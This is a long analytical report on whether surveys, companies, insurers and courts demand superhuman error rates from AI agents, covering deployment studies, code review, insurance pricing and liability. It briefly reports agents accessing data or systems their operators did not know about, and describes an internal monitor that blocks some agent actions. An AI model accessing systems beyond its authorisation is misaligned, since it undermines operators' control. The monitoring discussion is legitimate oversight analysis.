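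Spending caps are also consistent with a concern about errors. Suppose a shopper needs a minute to check an order, values that minute at 50 cents and would spot any mistake. If a missed mistake costs her the full price, she should skip the check only when the agent's error rate is below 2% for a $25 order, or below 0.5% for a $100 order. A shopper who would leave the agent alone at $25 but not at $100 is acting as if it gets between 0.5% and 2% of orders wrong. If agents became ten times as reliable, she should raise her cap tenfold.

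By the same reasoning, people should allow more when they can undo a mistake. In a survey by the advertising company RTB House, reported by Retail Dive, about a third of US millennials said they would let an agent buy items within a $250 budget, and 42% would if they could return the purchase within seven days. More than half still did not agree, even though the right to return removes most of the financial risk.

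Gottfried and colleagues asked people who did not use chatbots for their reasons. They could name several:

| Possible reason | Called it a major reason |
|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% |
| Don't trust the answers to be accurate | 45% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% |
| Others might judge them | 3% |

Many of these people worry about accuracy, but it is not the most common objection, and the published figures do not show how many have no other objection. Refusing to use a chatbot is also different from refusing to let an agent act alone. Still, halving the error rate would not help someone who worries about where her bank details go.

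In Wheeler and colleagues' analysis, privacy concern did not predict how much automation people wanted when trust was held constant. Privacy may still matter, because if people trust an agent less out of fear for their data, that effect would appear in the estimate for trust.

Developers can do less about people's enjoyment of a task. Accenture interviewed someone in Hong Kong who would happily leave detergent and rice to an agent but wanted to choose hotel rooms and airline seats themselves. According to Chain Store Age's *Accenture*, a trade report on the same survey, four in ten people wanted to stay involved in at least one part of shopping because they enjoy it or feel attached to a brand. Even an agent that never made a mistake would take that pleasure away. Few people enjoy paying invoices, so enjoyment should do less to slow the use of agents for office work.

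The wish for control is more ambiguous. Some people want to approve purchases because they expect errors, and they should feel less need to do so as errors become rarer. Others want to decide for themselves however reliable the agent is, or suspect it of serving someone else. Wright and colleagues found that perceived impartiality became a key requirement once consumers considered fully autonomous purchasing. An agent could order the right item at the right price every time and still favour shops that pay its provider. Wilson reports that 57% of Americans who would let AI buy for them wanted to see its reasoning every time, which could help with worries about either errors or bias.

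People may also want control because it is unclear who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. When YouGov asked likely users who should be primarily responsible for fixing an unwanted purchase, 33% chose the company offering the AI service, 28% the user and 22% the AI developer. People who expect to be blamed have a reason to approve each purchase themselves, even if mistakes are rare.

Making an agent more reliable gives people less reason to fear its errors, but it gives a clerk who worries about being replaced more reason to oppose it. Neither Pew's list of reasons nor the one in Wheeler and colleagues' questionnaire included job loss, so these surveys don't measure how common this objection is.

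Wheeler and colleagues asked people who wanted little or no automation why. The options included serious consequences of a mistake, a wish for human judgment, use of personal data and enjoyment of the task. The answers could separate most of these motives for each task, but the paper doesn't report them.

### No figure for the error rate people would accept

None of these surveys reports what error rate people would tolerate from an agent. The pollsters asked about amounts of money, types of product, comfort and trust. Besanson and Todeschini came closest by asking how important accuracy is, but someone who calls it extremely important might accept one mistake in a hundred or insist on fewer than one in ten thousand.

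The surveys therefore can't show that people hold agents to a superhuman standard. Most also didn't ask what respondents would let a human assistant do, and a shopper who caps an agent at $25 might give a new personal assistant the same limit. Wheeler and colleagues did measure trust in human workers, and the 0.4-point gap suggests some preference for people, but it doesn't show how many wrong payments respondents would accept.

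A better survey would describe one task and the human error rate on it, such as 15 wrongly paid invoices per thousand. It would then ask half of the respondents how few mistakes an agent must make before it can pay invoices without approval, and ask the other half the same question about a new clerk. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much more reliability people demand of agents. Respondents would also need to be able to answer "never, however few mistakes it makes", because the average would otherwise mix people who want a more reliable agent with people who don't want one at all.

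## Whether reliability concerns hold back companies

Unlike a shopper who caps an agent's spending at $25, a company that lets an agent act alone is also deciding for its staff, suppliers and customers. Surveys of companies seem to contradict each other. Many companies let their agents take only a few steps before a person intervenes, or have switched agents off after failures, but many also deploy agents they don't fully trust.

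### How much freedom companies give their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence that reliability concerns hold companies back. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that ran agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems already in production or in a pilot. In the 60 responses that gave the number of steps, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

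Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan its own work. One agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another investigates software outages but can only write a report for an engineer, who decides what to change.

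Practitioners most often ranked "core technical performance" as their top priority, with 38% putting it first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The category covers robustness and the ability to handle more users as well as reliability, so the share most worried about reliability itself may be smaller.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) interprets these findings as a sign that models are not yet reliable enough to work alone for long. But neither the paper nor the findings establish how reliable models would have to be. Only 39% of the teams had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Without that comparison, a team can't know whether its agent makes more mistakes than its staff.

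Among practitioners who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent. The teams mostly measured how long the work took, and a person usually checked the result. Their preference shows that an agent with a reviewer can beat the old process, but not whether an agent alone would outperform people.

The step counts are also hard to interpret, because a step might be looking up a single record or drafting a whole report. Interviewees gave reasons for the limits besides mistakes, including slow responses. Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached a pilot or production, so their results leave out companies that refused to use agents at all. The interviewed teams were using Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which are now several generations old.

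Executives expressed similar caution in other surveys. Fortune (2025) reports that 6% of 603 business and technology leaders fully trusted agents to run core processes by themselves, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that people verify 69% of the decisions agents make. Neither figure has an equivalent for human workers. A company that doesn't fully trust an agent with its core processes might not fully trust a new manager with them either, and it may check many of its employees' decisions too.

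### Agents that companies switched off

*The AI Production Paradox* (2026) by Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses, covers 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries. Of these, 62% worked for organisations that already had an AI agent communicating with customers, and 74% of those organisations had shut an agent down or rolled it back.

Sinch commissioned the study, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, although Sinch calls it independent. Sinch blames the failures on poor communications infrastructure, and it has a commercial interest in that diagnosis because it sells communications infrastructure. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between respondents' satisfaction with their infrastructure and their confidence in deploying AI. Both are opinions of the same people, so the correlation is weak evidence of what made the agents fail.

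In Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), respondents said whether a deployed agent had "ever" been rolled back or shut down because of a governance failure. This wording matters more than the survey's sponsor, because a company that switched off one of its ten agents for an afternoon counts the same as one that gave up on agents. Few seem to have given up, since 88% of respondents expected to have an agent in production by the end of 2026.

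The most common reason for rolling back an agent was the exposure of personal or customer data, which 31% of organisations reported. About a fifth cited hallucinations (confident but false answers) or a risk to the brand, and about a sixth couldn't trace what the agent had done. False answers therefore account for at most three in ten rollbacks.

None of this shows that companies held the agents to a stricter standard than their staff. Call-centre workers also leak data and give customers wrong information, and Sinch doesn't report how often the workers or the agents do so.

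The rollback rate was even higher, at 81%, among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature. Sinch suggests that these organisations monitor their agents better and so notice more failures. They may also have run more agents for longer, giving more chances for failure.

If Sinch is right, better monitoring can make agents look worse than people. Suppose an agent and a team of staff each handle 10,000 conversations and each get 1% wrong. A company that checks all of the agent's conversations but only 2% of the staff's will find about 100 mistakes by the agent and two by the staff. Its managers could then demand far fewer mistakes from the agent than from the staff while believing they hold both to the same standard.

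### Companies that deploy despite their doubts

A June 2026 survey by the technology publication VentureBeat seems to show companies deploying agents despite reliability concerns. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports that 66% of 157 firms already allowed some deployment without human review or were building systems to allow it within a year. Only 5% fully trusted the automated evaluations that would decide what to release. Half had deployed an agent or AI feature that passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures aren't statistically representative, as Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* notes.

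The 66% is weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks. It includes firms that only plan to allow such deployment and firms that skip review for just a few deployments. Also, according to Machine Learning Times, the question was about releasing changes to agents based on automated tests alone. A company could release a new version of its invoice agent that way and still have a clerk approve every payment the agent prepares.

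A manager can rely on tests she doesn't fully trust without being reckless. If she thinks they catch 95% of faults, relying on them may be sensible where a missed fault would do little harm.

VentureBeat repeated the survey in July. *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of firms that fully trusted automated evaluations had nearly tripled, although just under half still had agents that passed evaluations and then failed customers. Firms that had experienced such a failure were the most likely to remove people from the process, which may be because firms that automate more also have more failures to report. Because the sample was small and self-selected, some of the change in trust may come from different firms answering.

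Another VentureBeat finding suggests that many agents are not good enough yet. Oriserve, an AI vendor, reports in *573 Enterprise Leaders, Five Tech Layers, One Verdict* that 71% of technical leaders said a quarter or fewer of their deployed agents could complete multi-step work unsupervised. A company could decide to keep supervising the rest without holding them to a superhuman standard.

Monte Carlo, another seller of monitoring software, surveyed 260 engineers, architects and executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Sekuj (2026), in *New Monte Carlo Research*, reports that 64% of respondents, and 75% of the software developers and engineers, thought their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams felt fully prepared to support. Sekuj blames competitive pressure and recommends investing in better monitoring rather than slowing down.

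A team can be unprepared to support an agent that works well, for example because nobody knows how to trace its decisions. But builders who said they had deployed too fast reported some more serious problems: 63% had discovered an agent accessing data or systems they hadn't known about, and 36% couldn't disable a failing agent or roll it back within minutes.

Only 46% of builders and 58% of leaders said their organisation had documented and agreed criteria for when an agent is ready. This is some of the better evidence that superhuman thresholds are not a common barrier, because a company without written criteria is unlikely to be enforcing a rule such as "no more than one wrong payment in a thousand". Its managers may still reject agents over vaguer doubts.

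The surveys conflict less when adoption and autonomy are considered separately. A company can rush to launch an agent that answers customers' questions and still insist on approving every refund. Concerns about reliability may therefore delay the first use of an agent only a little but delay unsupervised operation a lot. Approval can be superficial, though. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports that 72% of data executives would approve agents' critical decisions without being able to review the reasoning.

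### What data would reveal a superhuman standard

Companies' records of the agents they turned down could show how common a superhuman standard is, if the records included error rates for both agents and staff. Suppose a company turned down 100 proposals to let an agent act alone. In 60 cases the agent made more mistakes than the staff, in 25 nobody had measured error rates, and in 15 the agent did at least as well as the staff. At most, those 15 refusals would be evidence of a superhuman standard.

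Even those 15 would need a closer look, because the company may also review its staff's work, or mistakes may cost enough to justify paying a reviewer. The company holds AI agents to a higher standard only if it would let an equally accurate employee do the same work without that review.

A company's response to a better model could show how reliable it wants an agent to be. Say the staff get 1% of invoices wrong and a new model cuts the agent's error rate from 2% to 0.5%. If the company drops its reviewer soon after confirming the improvement, it probably wanted the agent only to match its staff. If it keeps the reviewer until the rate falls to 0.1%, it wanted more, either because mistakes are expensive or because it trusts machines less than people. The delay would be the time between the agent matching the staff and the company letting it work alone, minus the months needed to collect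 enough trials. None of the surveys above recorded these dates.

### Why coding went first

Companies have gone furthest in delegating work to agents in software development. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that businesses using its models through its API used them heavily for coding. It classified 77% of all business uses through the API as automation, compared with about half of uses in its chat application.

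Computers can check much of the work in software development. Code has to compile, and developers write tests that run automatically after each change. Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case for this reason. The insurance-approval agent gets feedback only later, when somebody loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed. Only one of the 20 teams in their study let an agent explore without a fixed plan, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automated checks.

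Developers can also undo most changes, because they keep earlier versions of the code. On many software teams, colleagues already read each other's changes before adding them to the product, so they could review an agent's code the same way. Teams could therefore start using an agent without first deciding that it was as reliable as a person.

A very unreliable agent can be acceptable if tests catch most of its faults and the rest are cheap to fix. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a fault, tests catch 80% of the faults, and each remaining fault costs $500 to find and undo. The average loss is then $10 per change, so a $40 human review isn't worth it even if it catches every remaining fault. If each remaining fault instead costs $50,000 because it permanently deletes customers' records, the average loss is $1,000 per change, and a $40 review that catches only half of those faults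 saves an average of $500 per change.

The same reasoning appears in interviews with software staff. When Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers, they said they tended to delegate work whose results were easy to verify, and code whose quality didn't matter much. They kept for themselves the design decisions that depended on knowledge of the organisation.

Coding may lead for reasons other than being easy to check. Models may be better at code than at other office work, and the people who build agents are programmers who can try them on their own jobs first. A comparison within software would help separate these causes. If companies are much slower to let agents change a payment database than an internal dashboard, even when the agents are equally accurate on both, the damage a mistake could do is probably holding them back.

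### When agents write more code than people can review

Code review worked well as a safeguard while people wrote most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

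The company met the goal after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests, and the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

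Scaling these shares by the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. He and colleagues attribute the shift to demand for review outgrowing the company's capacity. They don't report that the company first showed the agents' error rate to be low enough. So companies may relax a reliability demand that depends on human review when there is too much work to review, even if managers would prefer a stricter standard.

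Code quality at the company doesn't seem to have dropped suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, these measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may see a smaller increase in code.

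This is also one of the few cases where we can compare how AI's work and people's work are treated. People already reviewed 89% of pull requests before AI wrote much of the code, so the review requirement was not a special demand on AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. But they received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Reviewers may have been stricter with AI, or the AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways the adjustment missed.

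*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes a broader comparison, of between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. People reviewed only about half of the pull requests from a group the paper calls "fleet operators" even before agents arrived, and that share later fell below 30%.

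If companies and projects held AI-written code to a much stricter standard, people would probably review it more often than human-written code. In these figures, they review it about as often or less. The figures don't rule out a stricter standard within each review. Some of the code counted as human-written was also probably AI-written, because some AI use leaves no trace.

### How AI companies use their own agents

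AI companies can use agents internally without approval from customers or outside insurers. If such approval were the main obstacle to deploying agents, these companies should be far ahead of others in using them for the same kind of work.

Anthropic's engineers and researchers were still cautious about delegating work to its model, Claude, in August 2025. In a survey of 132 of them, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some may have meant work that needed no checking, and others work that needed only a light check. Staff surveys like this one are imprecise. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from them. Over the six months before the survey, the number of actions Claude's coding agent typically took before needing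 human input had risen from about 10 to about 20.

A year later, Anthropic was delegating much more. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At "leads", the second-highest level, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't reach full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

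Anthropic produced the rating itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it benefits if customers believe the model can do a lot by itself.

Supervising a task is different from approving each action. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions over the month. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, a monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. Each week, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts after the fact, and about 50 of them reach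 a person.

Nearly all of these agents' actions are therefore unsupervised in the sense used for invoices. A person is responsible for the whole task and can reject the result. The rate of blocked decisions doesn't measure how often the agents make mistakes, because the monitor may block harmless actions and miss harmful ones, and it isn't meant to catch every ordinary bug.

Anthropic may also be one of the few companies with agents that match its staff on some work. According to TokenFeed's summary of a post Anthropic published in June, the company claimed that Claude's code had reached the quality of human code, though people were still reviewing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review had become the bottleneck. If the claim is right, human review was slowing down an agent whose code was already as good as people's. But engineers routinely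 review each other's code, so Anthropic may have been asking no more of Claude than of an engineer.

The growth from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that Anthropic's reliability demands are not keeping Claude out of large parts of the company's work. Claude still doesn't work fully autonomously, which suggests that removing outside approval isn't enough to end supervision. Claude may not yet be able to choose, carry out and deploy a whole project, or Anthropic may want a person in charge even where Claude can.

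Anthropic's experience may not carry over to a bank or a hospital. Much of its work is code, which is easy to test and undo, and its staff know the model unusually well. It also uses Claude's mistakes to improve its product, so a failed experiment hurts it less than it would hurt a customer. A better test would compare how much autonomy AI companies and banks give the same agent on similar internal software. If the banks' agents were just as accurate but needed approval far more often, customers, regulators or insurers would be more likely causes of the delay than the agents' performance.

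## How insurance, warranties and liability set a tolerated error rate

An insurer can set a tolerated error rate through its premiums without ever naming one. It charges for the losses it expects an agent to cause, and if the premium is more than the agent saves, the company has a reason to keep a human clerk instead. Liability rules and contracts have a similar effect because they determine who pays for a mistake.

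### How an insurer prices an agent's mistakes

Underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask companies applying for cover structured questions about how they govern AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some insurers also run simulations to see how often an AI system makes mistakes, which Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls a de facto audit. Testudo, a British insurer of AI risks, planned to sell its policy without invasive audits, as Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports. Skipping audits makes the policy easier to buy, but the insurer knows less about how reliable each customer's AI is.

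The insurer multiplies its estimate of the error rate by the cost of a mistake. If the agent gets 0.01% of invoices wrong and each mistake costs $50,000, the expected loss is $5 per invoice. The insurer then adds a loading to cover its expenses, its profit and the risk that its estimate is too low. With a loading of 50%, the premium is $7.50 per invoice.

Estimating the error rate is the hard part. Suppose the agent has processed 3,000 test invoices without a mistake. By the rule of three, this shows only that its error rate is probably below 0.1%. If the insurer considered every error rate equally likely before the test, it would now expect about one mistake in 3,000 invoices and charge a premium of $25 per invoice. The premium would fall to $9.50, which is all the agent saves compared with the clerk, only after about 7,900 invoices without a mistake. An insurer that has seen claims from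 many companies using the same agent could start from a better estimate, which is one of its main advantages over a company with only its own records.

The company also bears the first part of each loss, called the deductible, and everything above the policy's limit. How the policy counts losses can matter as much as either figure. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by a British law firm, warns that thousands of actions by an agent might count as one event or as many. Suppose an agent makes 200 wrong payments of $5,000 each, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per event. The insurer pays $990,000 if the payments count as one event, but nothing if each is a separate event, because each loss is then smaller than the deductible.

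The insurer may also attach conditions, such as human approval of every payment above a certain amount. Fewer mistakes by the agent can lower the premium, but if the policy requires approval whatever the error rate, better reliability won't make unsupervised payments above that amount insurable.

At renewal, the insurer reviews the company's claims, and bad luck can make a good agent look unreliable. An agent with an error rate of 0.01% that pays 12,000 of these invoices a year makes 1.2 mistakes in an average year, but it has about a one-in-eight chance of making three or more. Three mistakes suggest an error rate of 0.025%. Even if the insurer gives that year only a quarter of the weight in its new estimate, the premium rises from $7.50 to about $10.30 per invoice. Insuring the agent then costs more than the agent saves, even though its true error rate is still 0.01%.

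### The highest error rate at which insured deployment pays

A company that insures the whole loss comes out ahead if the premium is lower than what the agent saves on each task. If *a* is the agent's error rate and *L* the loss per mistake, then:

*a* < saving per task / (*L* × (1 + loading))

The clerk costs $10 per invoice and the agent $0.50, so using the agent saves $9.50. If each error causes a $50,000 loss and insurance adds a 50% loading, the highest acceptable error rate is 9.50 / 75,000, or about 0.013%. The clerk's error rate is 0.1%, so the agent can make at most about an eighth as many errors as the clerk.

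Nobody in this calculation has to distrust machines. The standard is superhuman because the company compares the agent's full cost, including its mistakes, with the clerk's wages alone. If the company counted the clerk's mistakes as well, the result would be very different:

| What the company counts | Highest error rate for the agent | Compared with the clerk's 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's premium, but none of the clerk's mistakes | 0.013% | About an eighth |
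| The agent's premium and the clerk's average losses, uninsured | 0.079% | About four-fifths |
| Premiums for both on the same terms | 0.113% | Slightly higher |

If both were insured, the agent could make slightly more mistakes than the clerk and still be cheaper. The insurance loading alone makes the standard only a little stricter than parity. Most of the gap comes from not counting the clerk's mistakes.

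A company could easily make this error, because it is billed for the agent's premium, while the clerk's mistakes may be scattered through the accounts as write-offs. The error is more likely where expensive mistakes are rare. At 12,000 invoices a year, the clerk would make about 12 mistakes of $50,000 each, and no finance department would overlook a $600,000 loss. At 200 invoices a year, he would make about one every five years, and his manager might well assume that he never makes any.

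Cutting the error rate from 0.1% to 0.013% takes about three halvings, a delay of about one year if each halving takes four months, or four and a half years if each takes 18 months. The company could avoid this delay by keeping better accounts, without improving the agent.

A larger deductible raises the highest acceptable error rate only slightly. If the company bears the first $25,000 of each loss, it pays the loading only on the rest, and the acceptable rate rises from 0.013% to 0.015%. With no insurance it is 0.019%, still about a fifth of the clerk's rate if the company ignores his mistakes.

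Human approval makes more difference. If the company adds the $4 review that catches 80% of errors, and the insurer lowers the premium to match, the agent is cheaper than the clerk's wages at any error rate below about 0.037%, nearly three times the limit for an unreviewed agent. The loading also makes the review worth keeping for longer as the agent improves. Without insurance, the review costs more than it saves once the agent's error rate is below 0.01%. With a 50% loading, each error that the review prevents saves $75,000 in premiums, so the threshold falls to about 0.0067%. Insurance can therefore make it easier for a company to use an agent, while giving it more reason to keep human review.

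### Older policies and the new exclusions

Most companies haven't bought a policy written for AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to Hindustan Times. Insurers call this silent cover.

Silent cover can make companies more tolerant of errors while it lasts. Suppose an older policy covers losses from wrong payments above a $10,000 deductible, and the insurer doesn't know that an agent has replaced the clerk. Each $50,000 mistake then costs the company $10,000, and the insurer pays the rest. Even if the company ignores the clerk's mistakes, it can accept an error rate of up to 0.095%, more than seven times the limit under a policy priced for the agent. If claims raised its premiums, the company would later pay for some of those mistakes itself.

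Insurers have been preparing to end this. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy language for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which covers claims by other people for injuries, damaged property and wrongs such as defamation. Independent Agent describes three of the forms:

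| Form | Losses it excludes when they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

These forms matter less for an invoice agent than headlines suggest. CG 35 08, published as Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), names only "bodily injury" and "property damage". A payment to the wrong supplier normally causes neither, so a general liability policy would be unlikely to pay for it even without the exclusion.

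Generative AI exclusions matter to a builder whose AI tool miscalculates the load on a beam. Under CG 40 47, a claim only has to arise out of generative AI to be excluded. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) explains that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole project.

W. R. Berkley, another US insurer, has written a broader exclusion that would also affect office work. Berkley introduced it for policies that protect directors, trustees and professionals, and it applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, according to Carrier Management. If a bookkeeping firm used an agent to pay its clients' invoices and the agent made a mistake, the firm's insurance against professional errors would normally cover it, but this exclusion could remove that cover.

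None of these exclusions depends on an error rate, so an agent that gets one invoice in a million wrong is excluded just like one that gets one in ten wrong. If a company refuses to deploy agents because of an exclusion, a more reliable model wouldn't change its decision unless the insurer also changed the policy.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

Insurers in most US states must file policy forms with regulators, and the number of filings has grown quickly. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, counted 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, with 2,369 in force. Regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to reporting that CSIS cites.

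A filing in force lets an insurer add the exclusion to its policies, but it doesn't show that any customer's policy has one. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states would also presumably be counted 40 times. Aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. An AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts the standard forms automatically.

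Sources agree less on how many policies contain an exclusion. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" them. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* says the rollout has been limited so far and advises companies to worry more about older exclusions that don't mention AI but could still apply to it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Carrier Management, expects rapid adoption but says nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until renewals come in. Testudo's co-founder, who had a policy to sell to companies that lost cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately.

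Brokers are also resisting AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will recommend that clients look elsewhere if their insurers impose them. Its chief executive warned in October that a broad exclusion would create confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, and that insurers have become the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the US. That seems too strong for 2026, when companies were deploying agents widely and most of them still had silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI. Exclusions therefore can't yet have held back much of this work. The argument would be stronger if exclusions became common at renewal and customers began demanding proof of AI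 cover from their suppliers.

### Policies written for AI agents

A few insurers sell the cover that others are preparing to withdraw. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. A company whose agent pays 1,000 invoices a month could use up that limit if a faulty update made the agent get every payment wrong for a month and each mistake lost $50,000.

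The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with certification, using a risk and safety framework for agents called AIUC-1 (Fortune, 2025). In principle, a shared certificate could spare each buyer from collecting thousands of trials of its own. It would be most useful if the buyer's invoices resembled the cases the certifier tested and the agent hadn't changed since. AIUC has a reason to certify carefully if it has to pay when a certified agent fails, but it also earns more by selling more certificates and policies.

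Cowbell, an insurer of smaller businesses, has announced a policy for US companies that use AI agents, available from 1 January 2027. It pays after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy may cover the cost of investigating, claims by other people and money that the company can't recover.

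Insurance Journal describes the cover for lost money as applying to manipulation, unapproved actions and control failures. If an agent misreads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 and pays that amount within its spending limit, the mistake does not clearly fall into any of these categories, unless the company had a control that should have caught it. The company might be able to claim for correcting the output but not for the missing $11,250. A buyer who mainly worries about ordinary errors would need to check the policy's final wording.

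Some other policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, Bloomberg Law reports, so a company whose supplier replaces the model every few months might have to get each new version approved. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the company can't explain. That could exclude most agents, since Anthropic has told investors that developers can't fully control what a model does.

### What the law and contracts require

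Liability insurance pays only what the company owes, so the error rate a company can afford also depends on the law. If a bookkeeping firm's agent sends a client's $50,000 to the wrong supplier, whether the firm has to repay the client depends on what kind of liability applies.

Under negligence, the firm has to pay if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The company in the invoice case used the same comparison to decide when to drop its reviewer, so a firm that skipped the review while the agent's error rate was above 0.01% would be negligent by Hand's test. Courts seldom do the arithmetic, but they ask what precautions were available. If the firm took reasonable care and a mistake still gets through, it isn't liable for negligence, and the client bears the loss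 unless their contract provides otherwise.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that an AI system's error rate may matter little in court. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the tribunal held the airline responsible for information on its own website. The tribunal didn't set an acceptable error rate, and its ruling doesn't bind other courts.

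Under negligence law, a company that supervises carefully might even owe less for an agent's mistakes than for a clerk's. An employer usually has to pay for harm that a careless employee causes at work, even if it trained and supervised him well. Stewarts argues that a claimant is unlikely to succeed merely by showing that an agent went rogue, and would have to show that its operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain the damage. Courts might not agree, because in *Moffatt* the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

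Strict product liability doesn't depend on whether anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm that defects cause. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts will have to decide what people are entitled to expect from AI. If people expect machines not to make mistakes, as the Swedish women in the mammography study did, this test could become stricter than the human baseline.

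Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it won't help the bookkeeping firm's client if the client is a company. It covers death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. It could matter a lot for a household robot but hardly at all for business payments. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms in the US and compulsory insurance for certain uses. If the firm were strictly liable for every wrong payment, it would have to pay even after taking reasonable care, so its premium would reflect all of the agent's expected losses, as in the formula above.

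Business customers mostly depend on their contracts, which AI vendors have used to limit what they owe. For example, OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals offered the service "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees. If the invoice agent came with a cap of one year's fees, a company that paid $0.50 for each of 12,000 invoices could recover at most $6,000, or 12% of a single $50,000 mistake. CSIS notes that such caps leave the remaining risk with the companies that deploy AI.

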